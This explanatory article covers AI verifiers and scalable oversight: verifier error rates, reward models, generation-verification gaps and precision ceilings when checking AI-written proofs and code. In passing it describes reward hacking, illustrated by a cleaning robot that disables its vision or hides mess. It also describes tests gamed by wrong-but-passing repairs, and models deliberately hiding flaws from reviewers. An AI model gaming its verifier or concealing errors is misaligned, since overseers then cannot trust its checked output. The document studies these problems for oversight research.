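# AI verifiers for reasoning that people cannot fully check

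## What are AI verifiers, and when can people no longer check their work?

An AI verifier is a program or an AI model that judges the output of another AI system. Some verifiers accept or reject an answer, and others give it a score. Developers use verifiers to choose which of a model's answers to keep. They also use them during training, when the verifier's judgments determine what the model learns to do. Both uses have grown because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write programs, analyses and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them.

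Suppose a model writes a twenty-page proof of an open problem in mathematics. A second model reads it and returns a report with the verdict "correct". The only mathematician available has an hour, but a careful reading would take her a week. She can spend the hour on a few pages of the proof or on the report, or she can simply trust the verdict.

In a similar case in 2026, three researchers, working with AI, drafted a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked an early draft in twelve separate rounds and found no error. Another AI verifier, OSVerify, then found an error that affected three places in the argument, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). That account comes from people who work on OSVerify, and they can be expected to choose cases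 that make it look good.

### The basic terms

The model that writes a proof is the generator, and the model that checks it is the verifier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which introduced OSVerify, defines a verifier as a rule V(x, y) that takes a problem x and a proposed solution y and returns either "pass" or "reject". If a verifier returns a number instead, someone has to choose the threshold above which a solution passes.

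A judge is a verifier, human or model, that gives a verdict after reading an answer and any arguments about it. The mathematician becomes a judge if she receives a list of suspected errors along with the proof. A model that compiles such a list is a critic.

Ground truth is whether the proof is in fact correct, regardless of any verifier's verdict. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI at hard tasks, Leike (2024) describes a yes-or-no question whose true answer exists but cannot usually be obtained. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as a better expert's opinion or the result of running code.

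A verdict can depart from ground truth in two directions.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is correct | True positive | False negative: a good proof goes to waste |
| Proof is wrong | False positive: an error gets through | True negative |

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. The mathematician most wants to know the chance that an accepted proof is wrong, which depends on both rates and on how often the generator is correct. Say the generator writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are correct, and both of the verifier's error rates are 10%. The verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct proofs and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so an accepted proof is as likely to be wrong as right.

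Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The verifier in the example gives the right verdict 90 times out of 100, but so would a verifier that rejected everything. Nie and colleagues make the same point about scientific discovery, where correct solutions are rare. They prefer to set a low false negative rate first and then reject as many wrong solutions as possible, because a human expert will still read whatever passes. A false positive then wastes some of the expert's time, but a false negative may mean missing a discovery. False positives matter more when no expert reads the results, because nobody checks the proof before someone relies on it.

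### How a verdict changes a model

Reinforcement learning is a way of adjusting a model according to a numerical reward. With a verifier supplying the reward, one round of it goes like this:

1. The generator writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight proofs.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
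4. It then makes small changes to the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Text like that of the above-average attempts becomes a little more probable, and text like that of the others a little less.

The program repeats this over many problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula for a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The size and direction of the push for attempt *i*, which researchers call its advantage, is

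A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the attempt's reward (in practice the denominator also contains a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). If the verifier accepts two of the eight proofs, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each accepted proof then gets a push of about +1.73 and each rejected one a push of about −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

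The calculation doesn't use ground truth. If one of the two accepted proofs rests on a false lemma, the update makes the model more likely to write that lemma, along with the rest of the proof. Reward hacking is learning to score well with the verifier without doing the task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that disables its own vision because it is rewarded when it sees no mess in the office.

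Training methods differ mainly in what supplies the reward in the second step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a sample of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores the far larger number of answers that nobody reads.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with an AI judge. In Constitutional AI, the best-known early example, people choose and write a set of principles, and a model judges answers against them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes these principles as partly replacing continuous human judgement.

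The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks answers using an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model, and credit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. RLVR is cheap and needs no human raters, and many researchers assumed that a model could hardly game it.

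Only some of the options in this list are practical for the twenty-page proof. A proof in ordinary prose has no answer key, and if each human rating takes a week, people can produce very few training examples. The remaining option is an AI judge, unless somebody can first translate the proof into a form that a program can check.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier extracts the final answer and matches it against a key. It typically errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares strings of characters may treat them as different. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers mathematically identical to the key. Answer matching also doesn't check the reasoning, so it rewards what *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark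 for verifiers, calls the "lucky guess", a right answer from faulty reasoning. It can't check a proof, because the last line is the theorem to be proved, which is known in advance.

For computer programs, a verifier can run the code on a set of tests. This kind of verifier tends to err by accepting wrong programs, because tests cover only some of the situations a program will meet. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker searched for repairs known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

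Proof checkers are stricter: they are small programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A checker establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to read that statement to judge whether it means what the mathematician intended.

Outside these areas the verifier is usually itself a trained model. An outcome reward model reads the whole answer and returns a single score. This is the least helpful kind for the mathematician, since a score of 0.93 doesn't show her which page to check. A process reward model scores each step, so a low score on page 13 shows her where to spend the hour. But training one requires somebody to label individual steps as right or wrong, at a cost that *OPV* (2025), a paper on checking long chains of reasoning, calls "prohibitive". Stronger models can do the labelling instead, but their ability then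 limits the verifier that learns from them.

A generative verifier writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes reward models of this type, some of which assess whole answers and others steps. A human reader can check specific claims in the written critique, such as the claim that a lemma fails when n = 2. OSVerify works this way, using one component to propose possible errors in the proof and another to decide whether each is not a real error, a minor one or serious enough to invalidate the proof.

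Developers also combine different kinds of verifiers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of running a program's tests first and then using a trained judge to assess its style, explanation or safety.

The reliability of a check depends a good deal on which kind of verifier did it. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey compared a rule-based checker with a language model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other models lean towards rejection. In another study, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A mathematician who is told that "an AI has checked" a proof therefore learns very little until she knows how that AI errs on similar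 proofs.

### How human checking falls short

In principle, a person can check any verifier by redoing its work, but this fails in practice for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some work is too long for people to check. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, that runs to 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Programs checked it within a day, but nobody will read all of it. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, compares it with older proofs such as the classification of the finite simple groups, which is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors and which no referee ever read in full. An ordinary manuscript can also be too long if the reader doubts that checking it is worth the effort. Fukui, a psychiatrist, sent a journal a long paper on a famous problem about magic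 squares. The reviewer declined to look for the error, saying that proofs of this problem almost always hide one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. When Fukui put the argument into Lean, it turned out to have a gap, as the reviewer had suspected.

Work can also lie beyond the checker's expertise, in which case more time does not help. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that websites for open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has vouched for the proof, and in several cases the people who submitted the proofs have said they are not qualified to check them. Alpöge was in a milder version of this position because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around his own proof when he released it.

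A third difficulty is that there may be too many items to check, even if each is short and familiar enough for some expert to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, three withdrawn proofs and fourteen others that had needed repairs. They add that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. By contrast, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution and expect releases like it to overwhelm people's limited attention.

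Mathematicians have begun to respond by using AI to check their own work. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. It also leaves people with more AI verdicts to assess.

Finally, the outcome may arrive too late. A ten-year forecast can eventually be checked against events, but training a model requires a reward now. Even in mathematics, errors can take years to surface. Fukui recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, long after publishing one of his important papers, that a key lemma in it was wrong. There are also outcomes nobody should wait for, such as Leike's example of whether a long series of actions by an AI agent will harm someone.

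### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues named this problem "scalable oversight" in 2016, when they listed it among five practical research problems in AI safety. They asked how a system could learn to behave well when people can only occasionally evaluate what they really want. For example, an office-cleaning robot should satisfy an owner who spends a few hours inspecting the result. No owner can do that for every training example, so the designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. But a robot can leave no visible dirt by hiding the mess under a rug. The approach they discussed at greatest length was to show the robot its true reward on a small fraction of attempts and have it learn which of the easier signals predict that reward, and when.

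In this version, the owner can tell whether the office is clean, and the only obstacle is the time it takes to look. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and others, mostly at Anthropic, used the term for a harder problem, supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. The mathematician faces the 2016 problem if she has an hour to settle a matter that would take her a week, and the 2022 problem if even a year would not be enough. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what is being evaluated as reasons for the research.

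Scalable oversight now usually means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge on their own, generally with help from other AI. The two main proposals are recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI helpers on easier evaluation tasks and use them on harder ones, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cited progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

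## Why does checking become the bottleneck?

Most plans for supervising AI on hard tasks rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. If that were always true, a mathematician could supervise a model far better at mathematics than she is, just as someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a finished one. How far it is true depends on the task, how good the model producing the answers is, and how much time the checker has for each answer.

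### When checking is easier than solving

In a Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain the digits 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error to solve. A person can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require knowing how the solver found the answer.

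In research mathematics too, a proof that is hard to find is sometimes quick to check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that there are no Landau-Siegel zeros, which would be exceptions to a pattern that number theorists expect in functions used to study primes. The question had been open for decades, but the proof was eight pages long, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green cut it to five. An expert can check a proof of that length in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

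Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the work of doing a task with the work of checking it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A model's plan for a company or a government can also be quick to propose and slow to evaluate.

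A long proof is hard to check for a different reason. One wrong step can invalidate it, so the reader has to check every step. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A reader with time for 100 steps, chosen at random, has a one-in-ten chance of reading the wrong one, and she may not recognise the error when she does. Leading models missed such an error in the draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

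How hard something is to check also depends on what the checker wants to know. Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of easy checking, because any layperson can quickly see whether it works, even though it takes a team years to build. That quick look shows whether the photos load, but finding out whether the site leaks passwords could take a specialist weeks.

Preparation can make checking cheaper, as Wei points out, but somebody has to write the answer key or the tests first.

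### The comparison with P and NP

People often support the hope with an idea from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid is a certificate that a Sudoku has a solution.

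As Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026, which researchers had long considered a warm-up for the main problem.

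Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that anything efficient to check is also efficient to compute. Arguments about AI usually need a loose claim of this sort. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would give them limited support, because the conjecture is about how the work grows on the hardest cases as problems get larger, not how many hours it takes to check one twenty-page proof.

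It also assumes that the checker has a complete certificate. A formal proof is one, because a program can check every line. A proof in ordinary prose leaves out steps that the author expects the reader to fill in, so the reader must do some of the solving herself. If she reaches a gap, a step she can't fill in, she may need days to be sure that the fault is in the proof and not in her.

For some claims, nobody knows how to produce a short certificate. One input that breaks a program is good evidence of a flaw, but the claim that the program has no flaws covers every possible input. This helps explain the interest in critics, since a person who could never certify a large program as safe may find it easy to confirm a flaw that a critic has shown her. However, confirming some flaws doesn't establish that there are no others.

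Complexity theory assumes a checker that follows its rules perfectly, but a language model can fail at a check that is simple in theory.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much checking actually helps. Let *f* be the generator, *x* a problem and *y* an answer, and let u(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The generator's average score is

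J(f) = E[u(x, y)], with x drawn from the task and y from f.

A verifier *g*, which has no access to the truth, gives each answer its own score, û_g(x, y). A function *w* turns that score into a weight, for instance 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Reweighting the generator's answers produces a new distribution,

f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)),

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement in the average score:

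gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of the kept answers are correct, a gap of 24 percentage points over the model's 40%. A verifier that accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate would produce no gap. The verifier's error rates limit how much filtering can raise accuracy, no matter how many answers the model writes.

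Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the maximum possible improvement. In the example, this is 24/60, or 0.4. The adjustment matters for strong generators because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

In most of the experiments, each model checked 128 of its own answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. The smallest models had no gap with nearly every checking method, although they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in a model's initial training, but the plain gap did not.

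Results on other tasks were less regular. These are the figures for three sizes of the model Qwen-2, measured by its number of parameters, on trivia questions and on small four-by-four Sudokus:

| Model size | Trivia: correct before checking | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: correct before checking | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
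| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

On trivia, checking added almost nothing for models of any size. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact has little to check its guess against. On Sudoku, checking almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but did nothing for the smaller ones. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in theory, but the smaller models couldn't do it. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudokus.

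Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between models' ability to recognise facts and their ability to recall them. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and they could still recognise it for longer than they could recall it after training moved on to unrelated facts. In most cases the gap closed once a model had seen the fact often enough. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It gave the right final score for only half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Letting models reason for longer did not close the gap.

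The two results probably differ because the candidate answers came from different sources. In the trivia test the models judged their own guesses, and a wrong guess is already plausible to the model that made it. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the models had not produced. They also found a weakness that matters for verifiers. After they retrained a model on a changed fact, it gave the new answer when asked but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

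### Why strong models' errors are harder to see

Song and colleagues also paired different models, and found that the gap shrank when they kept the verifier fixed and made the generator stronger. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this more closely, using 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones, as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator answered every problem 64 times. The verifiers judged a sample of these answers, half correct and half wrong where possible, without seeing the answer key. To compare generators fairly, the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once when measuring how often verifiers rejected wrong answers.

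On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. The verifiers' ability to recognise correct answers changed much less, rising slightly when the answers came from stronger models.

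A stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so the total number that get through may still fall. If the weaker model is wrong on 50 problems out of 100 and the stronger model on 15, this verifier misses 16 of the weaker model's errors and about 12 of the stronger model's. The number of errors falls by more than two thirds, but the number of undetected errors falls by only about a quarter.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of error models make. Weak models contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or stop before reaching an answer. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. If a solution omits one of five cases at the start, every later line may still follow from the one before, and a verifier that reads line by line will find nothing wrong. The researchers tested this explanation by having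 another model examine 98,782 wrong answers, and it found fewer surface errors in those from stronger models.

Strong models also check some of their own work before anyone else reads it, so the errors left in their answers have often survived one check already. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports finding phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

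Mistakes in the answer keys might account for part of the fall. More of a strong model's "wrong" answers would then actually be correct, and a verifier would be right to accept them. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the marking with several programs and two models, which deals with differences in format but cannot correct a wrong key.

Problem difficulty had a separate effect, mainly on how verifiers judged correct answers. In the same study, GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter (Gupta and Joshi). Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections involved an error in its own solution.

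### How much checking each answer gets

People can't fully check much of what AI now produces because they don't have enough time for each item. A programmer could eventually understand almost any single change an AI agent makes to a program by reading the surrounding code, running tests and going through the agent's log, but she couldn't do that for a thousand changes a day.

Suppose a team has 40 hours of expert time a week to check proofs. If a model writes four proofs a week, each gets ten hours. If it writes 400, each gets six minutes, and any error that takes longer than that to find will probably get through, even though the experts are just as good and the proofs are no harder. Martin Monperrus, who writes about AI-generated research papers, offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". At a week each, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician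 about fourteen years to check.

As generators produce more output, people have less time to check each item, and the errors left by stronger generators take longer to find. On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to find more errors per hour of human attention. A critic that directs the mathematician to page 13 is useful even if she would have found the error herself within a week. A team can also divide its time unevenly, skimming routine lemmas and spending two days on the one that everything else depends on. How soon a check is finished matters as well as how many hours it takes, because a verdict is less useful after an agent has already acted.

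The argument depends on more time eventually settling the matter. If checking for an error would take more hours than the whole project has, it makes no practical difference whether the check is impossible or just too slow. But no amount of reading will settle a question like the one about the diet. An average amount of time per item also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides a flaw, because the reviewer has to look everywhere the model could have hidden it.

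### Do verifiers improve along with generators?

There is evidence that better models also make better verifiers, which could let checking keep pace. Song and colleagues found that stronger verifiers produced larger gaps when the generator was held fixed. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave several models the same 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks and asked them to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. On one benchmark, a large model, GLM-5.2, achieved 65% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, while small models achieved 41–45%. The small models could produce working solutions but were much worse at picking them out.

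The improvement is uneven. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on correct and on wrong answers, where guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 0.65. When the generator was strong, replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o brought little benefit, and neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten points. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the plateau has probably moved. The pattern is still discouraging, because people most need help on the hardest problems.

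The choice of verifier also matters. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models better at solving problems gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker ones did. When such a model judged its own work, or that of others in its family, it was more likely to accept a wrong answer. It was more useful as a verifier for models from other families. Models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar. Training models to reason strengthened both effects.

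Using a verifier from a different developer could help, but it may still make the same mistakes as the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. For the developer of the strongest model, any outside verifier will also be weaker than the generator. Song and colleagues found that a weaker model checking a stronger one did not reliably improve the stronger model's answers.

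## How good can the chosen answer be when the verifier makes mistakes?

The simplest way to use a verifier involves no training. A model writes several answers to a problem, the verifier checks each one, and the user receives an answer that passed. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, a weak model could compensate with more attempts, as long as it was sometimes right. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, so accuracy eventually stops rising with more attempts. The limit depends on both the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

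### The success formula

Take a single problem, and let p be the chance that one sample from the generator is correct. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false positive rate. Then

a = tp is the chance that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it, and

s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts a sample, right or wrong.

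The generator writes N samples, and a program submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the program submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Choosing at random among the accepted samples is the same as shuffling all the samples and taking the first that passes. That sample is correct with probability a/s, however many rejected samples came before it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of submitting a correct answer:

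S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a longer one for several generators. Both assume that samples for the same problem are independent. This assumption fails if the generator keeps producing near-copies of one answer.

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so S approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, and drawing more samples cannot raise S above it.

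Suppose t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and p = 0.1. Then a = 0.09 and s = 0.18, so the ceiling is 50%, the same odds as for the hundred proofs in the first section. Ten samples give S = 0.5 × (1 − 0.82^10), or about 43%. A hundred samples almost certainly include a correct answer, but the program still submits a wrong answer half the time.

With one sample, S equals tp, which is less than p unless the verifier accepts every correct answer. Iyengar found this effect in data from a software agent on SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues without filtering, but only 25.1% when a model filtered out the repairs it judged unlikely to work. The filter threw away some good repairs, and there was no second attempt to replace them.

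### Why harder problems need a stricter verifier

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Before checking, the odds that a sample is correct are p to 1 − p. The verifier's acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 9 in the example. That turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, but odds of 1 to 99 into only 1 to 11. In the table, t is 0.9 throughout, and f is 0.1 in the middle two columns.

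| Chance that a sample is correct (p) | Success with ten samples | Precision ceiling | f needed for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 50% | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 8% | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.0001 |

When correct answers become ten times rarer, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts has to fall to roughly a tenth of what it was to keep the same ceiling. A verifier that works well on homework problems can therefore be nearly useless on open research problems, even if its error rates stay the same. The experiments in the previous section found that these rates often get worse in practice.

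Open problems in mathematics are a natural case of low p. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used AI to go through 700 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier filtered the candidate solutions before human experts graded the rest, and 13 of the problems were addressed. If 13 out of 700 candidate solutions were right, the verifier in the table would pass about 12 of them along with 69 wrong ones. Experts could feasibly check a list of that length, but most of it would be wrong, so it would not be fit to publish unchecked.

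A stricter verifier also needs more samples. The first acceptance takes 1/s samples on average, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. At p = 0.01, that is about nine samples when f = 0.1 and about a hundred when f = 0.001. But most of the answers accepted at f = 0.1 are wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues also relate the benefit of checking to Youden's index, J = t − f. In the notation used here, the ceiling exceeds the generator's own accuracy by p(1 − p)J/s. A verifier with J = 0 adds nothing, but J alone doesn't determine the ceiling, because s also depends on f. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has the same J as one with t = 0.81 and f = 0.01, but at p = 0.01 the first has a ceiling of 8% and the second 45%. When correct answers are rare, it is usually worth rejecting some of them to reject more wrong ones.

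If f is exactly zero, the ceiling is 100%, and rejecting correct answers only means more attempts are needed. A proof checker comes close to this, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the intended problem.

### Resampling code until it passes the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan stated the limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), two years before Iyengar's formula. They pointed out that resampling does not reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, although some researchers had hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying again until its program passed the tests.

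This was tested on two sets of small programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of hidden tests stood in for ground truth. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but wrongly cut decimals down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Programs that passed the verifier were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For several models, even the passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. These models can't catch up with GPT-4o by resampling, however much computing power they use.

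Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct than those accepted early. Each attempt is independent of the last, but a long run of rejections is evidence that the task is hard. They illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With these numbers, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and 42% if it comes on the third.

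Whether to make that third attempt depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If submitting a bug is no worse than submitting nothing, another attempt can only help, and Iyengar's S never falls as N grows. Stroebl and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty for each bug. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. At lower penalties, the best number varied a good deal between model families, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why.

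Iyengar's work uses this limit to forecast success rates. The formula gives the expected success at every N, and averaging it over problems of different difficulty gives the result for a whole benchmark. Accounting for these differences in difficulty changes the forecast a lot. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

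Iyengar also looked at how a verifier's error rates change with the generator. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, and found that it was higher for weak models. The two findings are compatible because, as in the previous section's example, a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, so the tests can accept fewer of them even when they catch a smaller share.

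Part of this problem can be fixed for verifiers that return a score, because the threshold for accepting an answer can be adjusted. A fixed set of tests has no such threshold. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine still favored the larger model's wrong answers, about as many as chance would produce. The fixed threshold had created the difference because the larger model's answers, both right and wrong, tended to score higher.

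### Choosing the top-scoring answer

Many systems use best-of-N, which submits the sample with the highest score instead of choosing among all those above a threshold. The quality of the chosen answer then depends on how reliable the verifier's very highest scores are.

Each threshold gives a pair of acceptance rates, t for correct answers and f for wrong ones. Plotting t against f for all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The threshold falls along the curve from the origin, where almost nothing passes, to the top-right end, where everything does. The slope at the origin, T′(0), is the ratio of t to f when only the highest-scoring answers pass.

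Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

This is the precision ceiling with t/f replaced by the slope. Resampling until an answer scores above a threshold leads to the same limit if the threshold keeps rising. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Top-score selection can therefore do much better than a threshold, or worse. Suppose again that p = 0.01, and that a threshold of 7 out of 10 gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, for a ceiling of 8%. If 10% of correct answers score a perfect 10 and only 0.01% of wrong ones do, the top-scoring answer from a very large sample is correct 91% of the time. If 2% of wrong answers score a perfect 10 instead, the top-scoring answer is correct only 5% of the time. This second verifier gives perfect scores to a certain kind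 of wrong answer, and a large enough sample will nearly always contain one.

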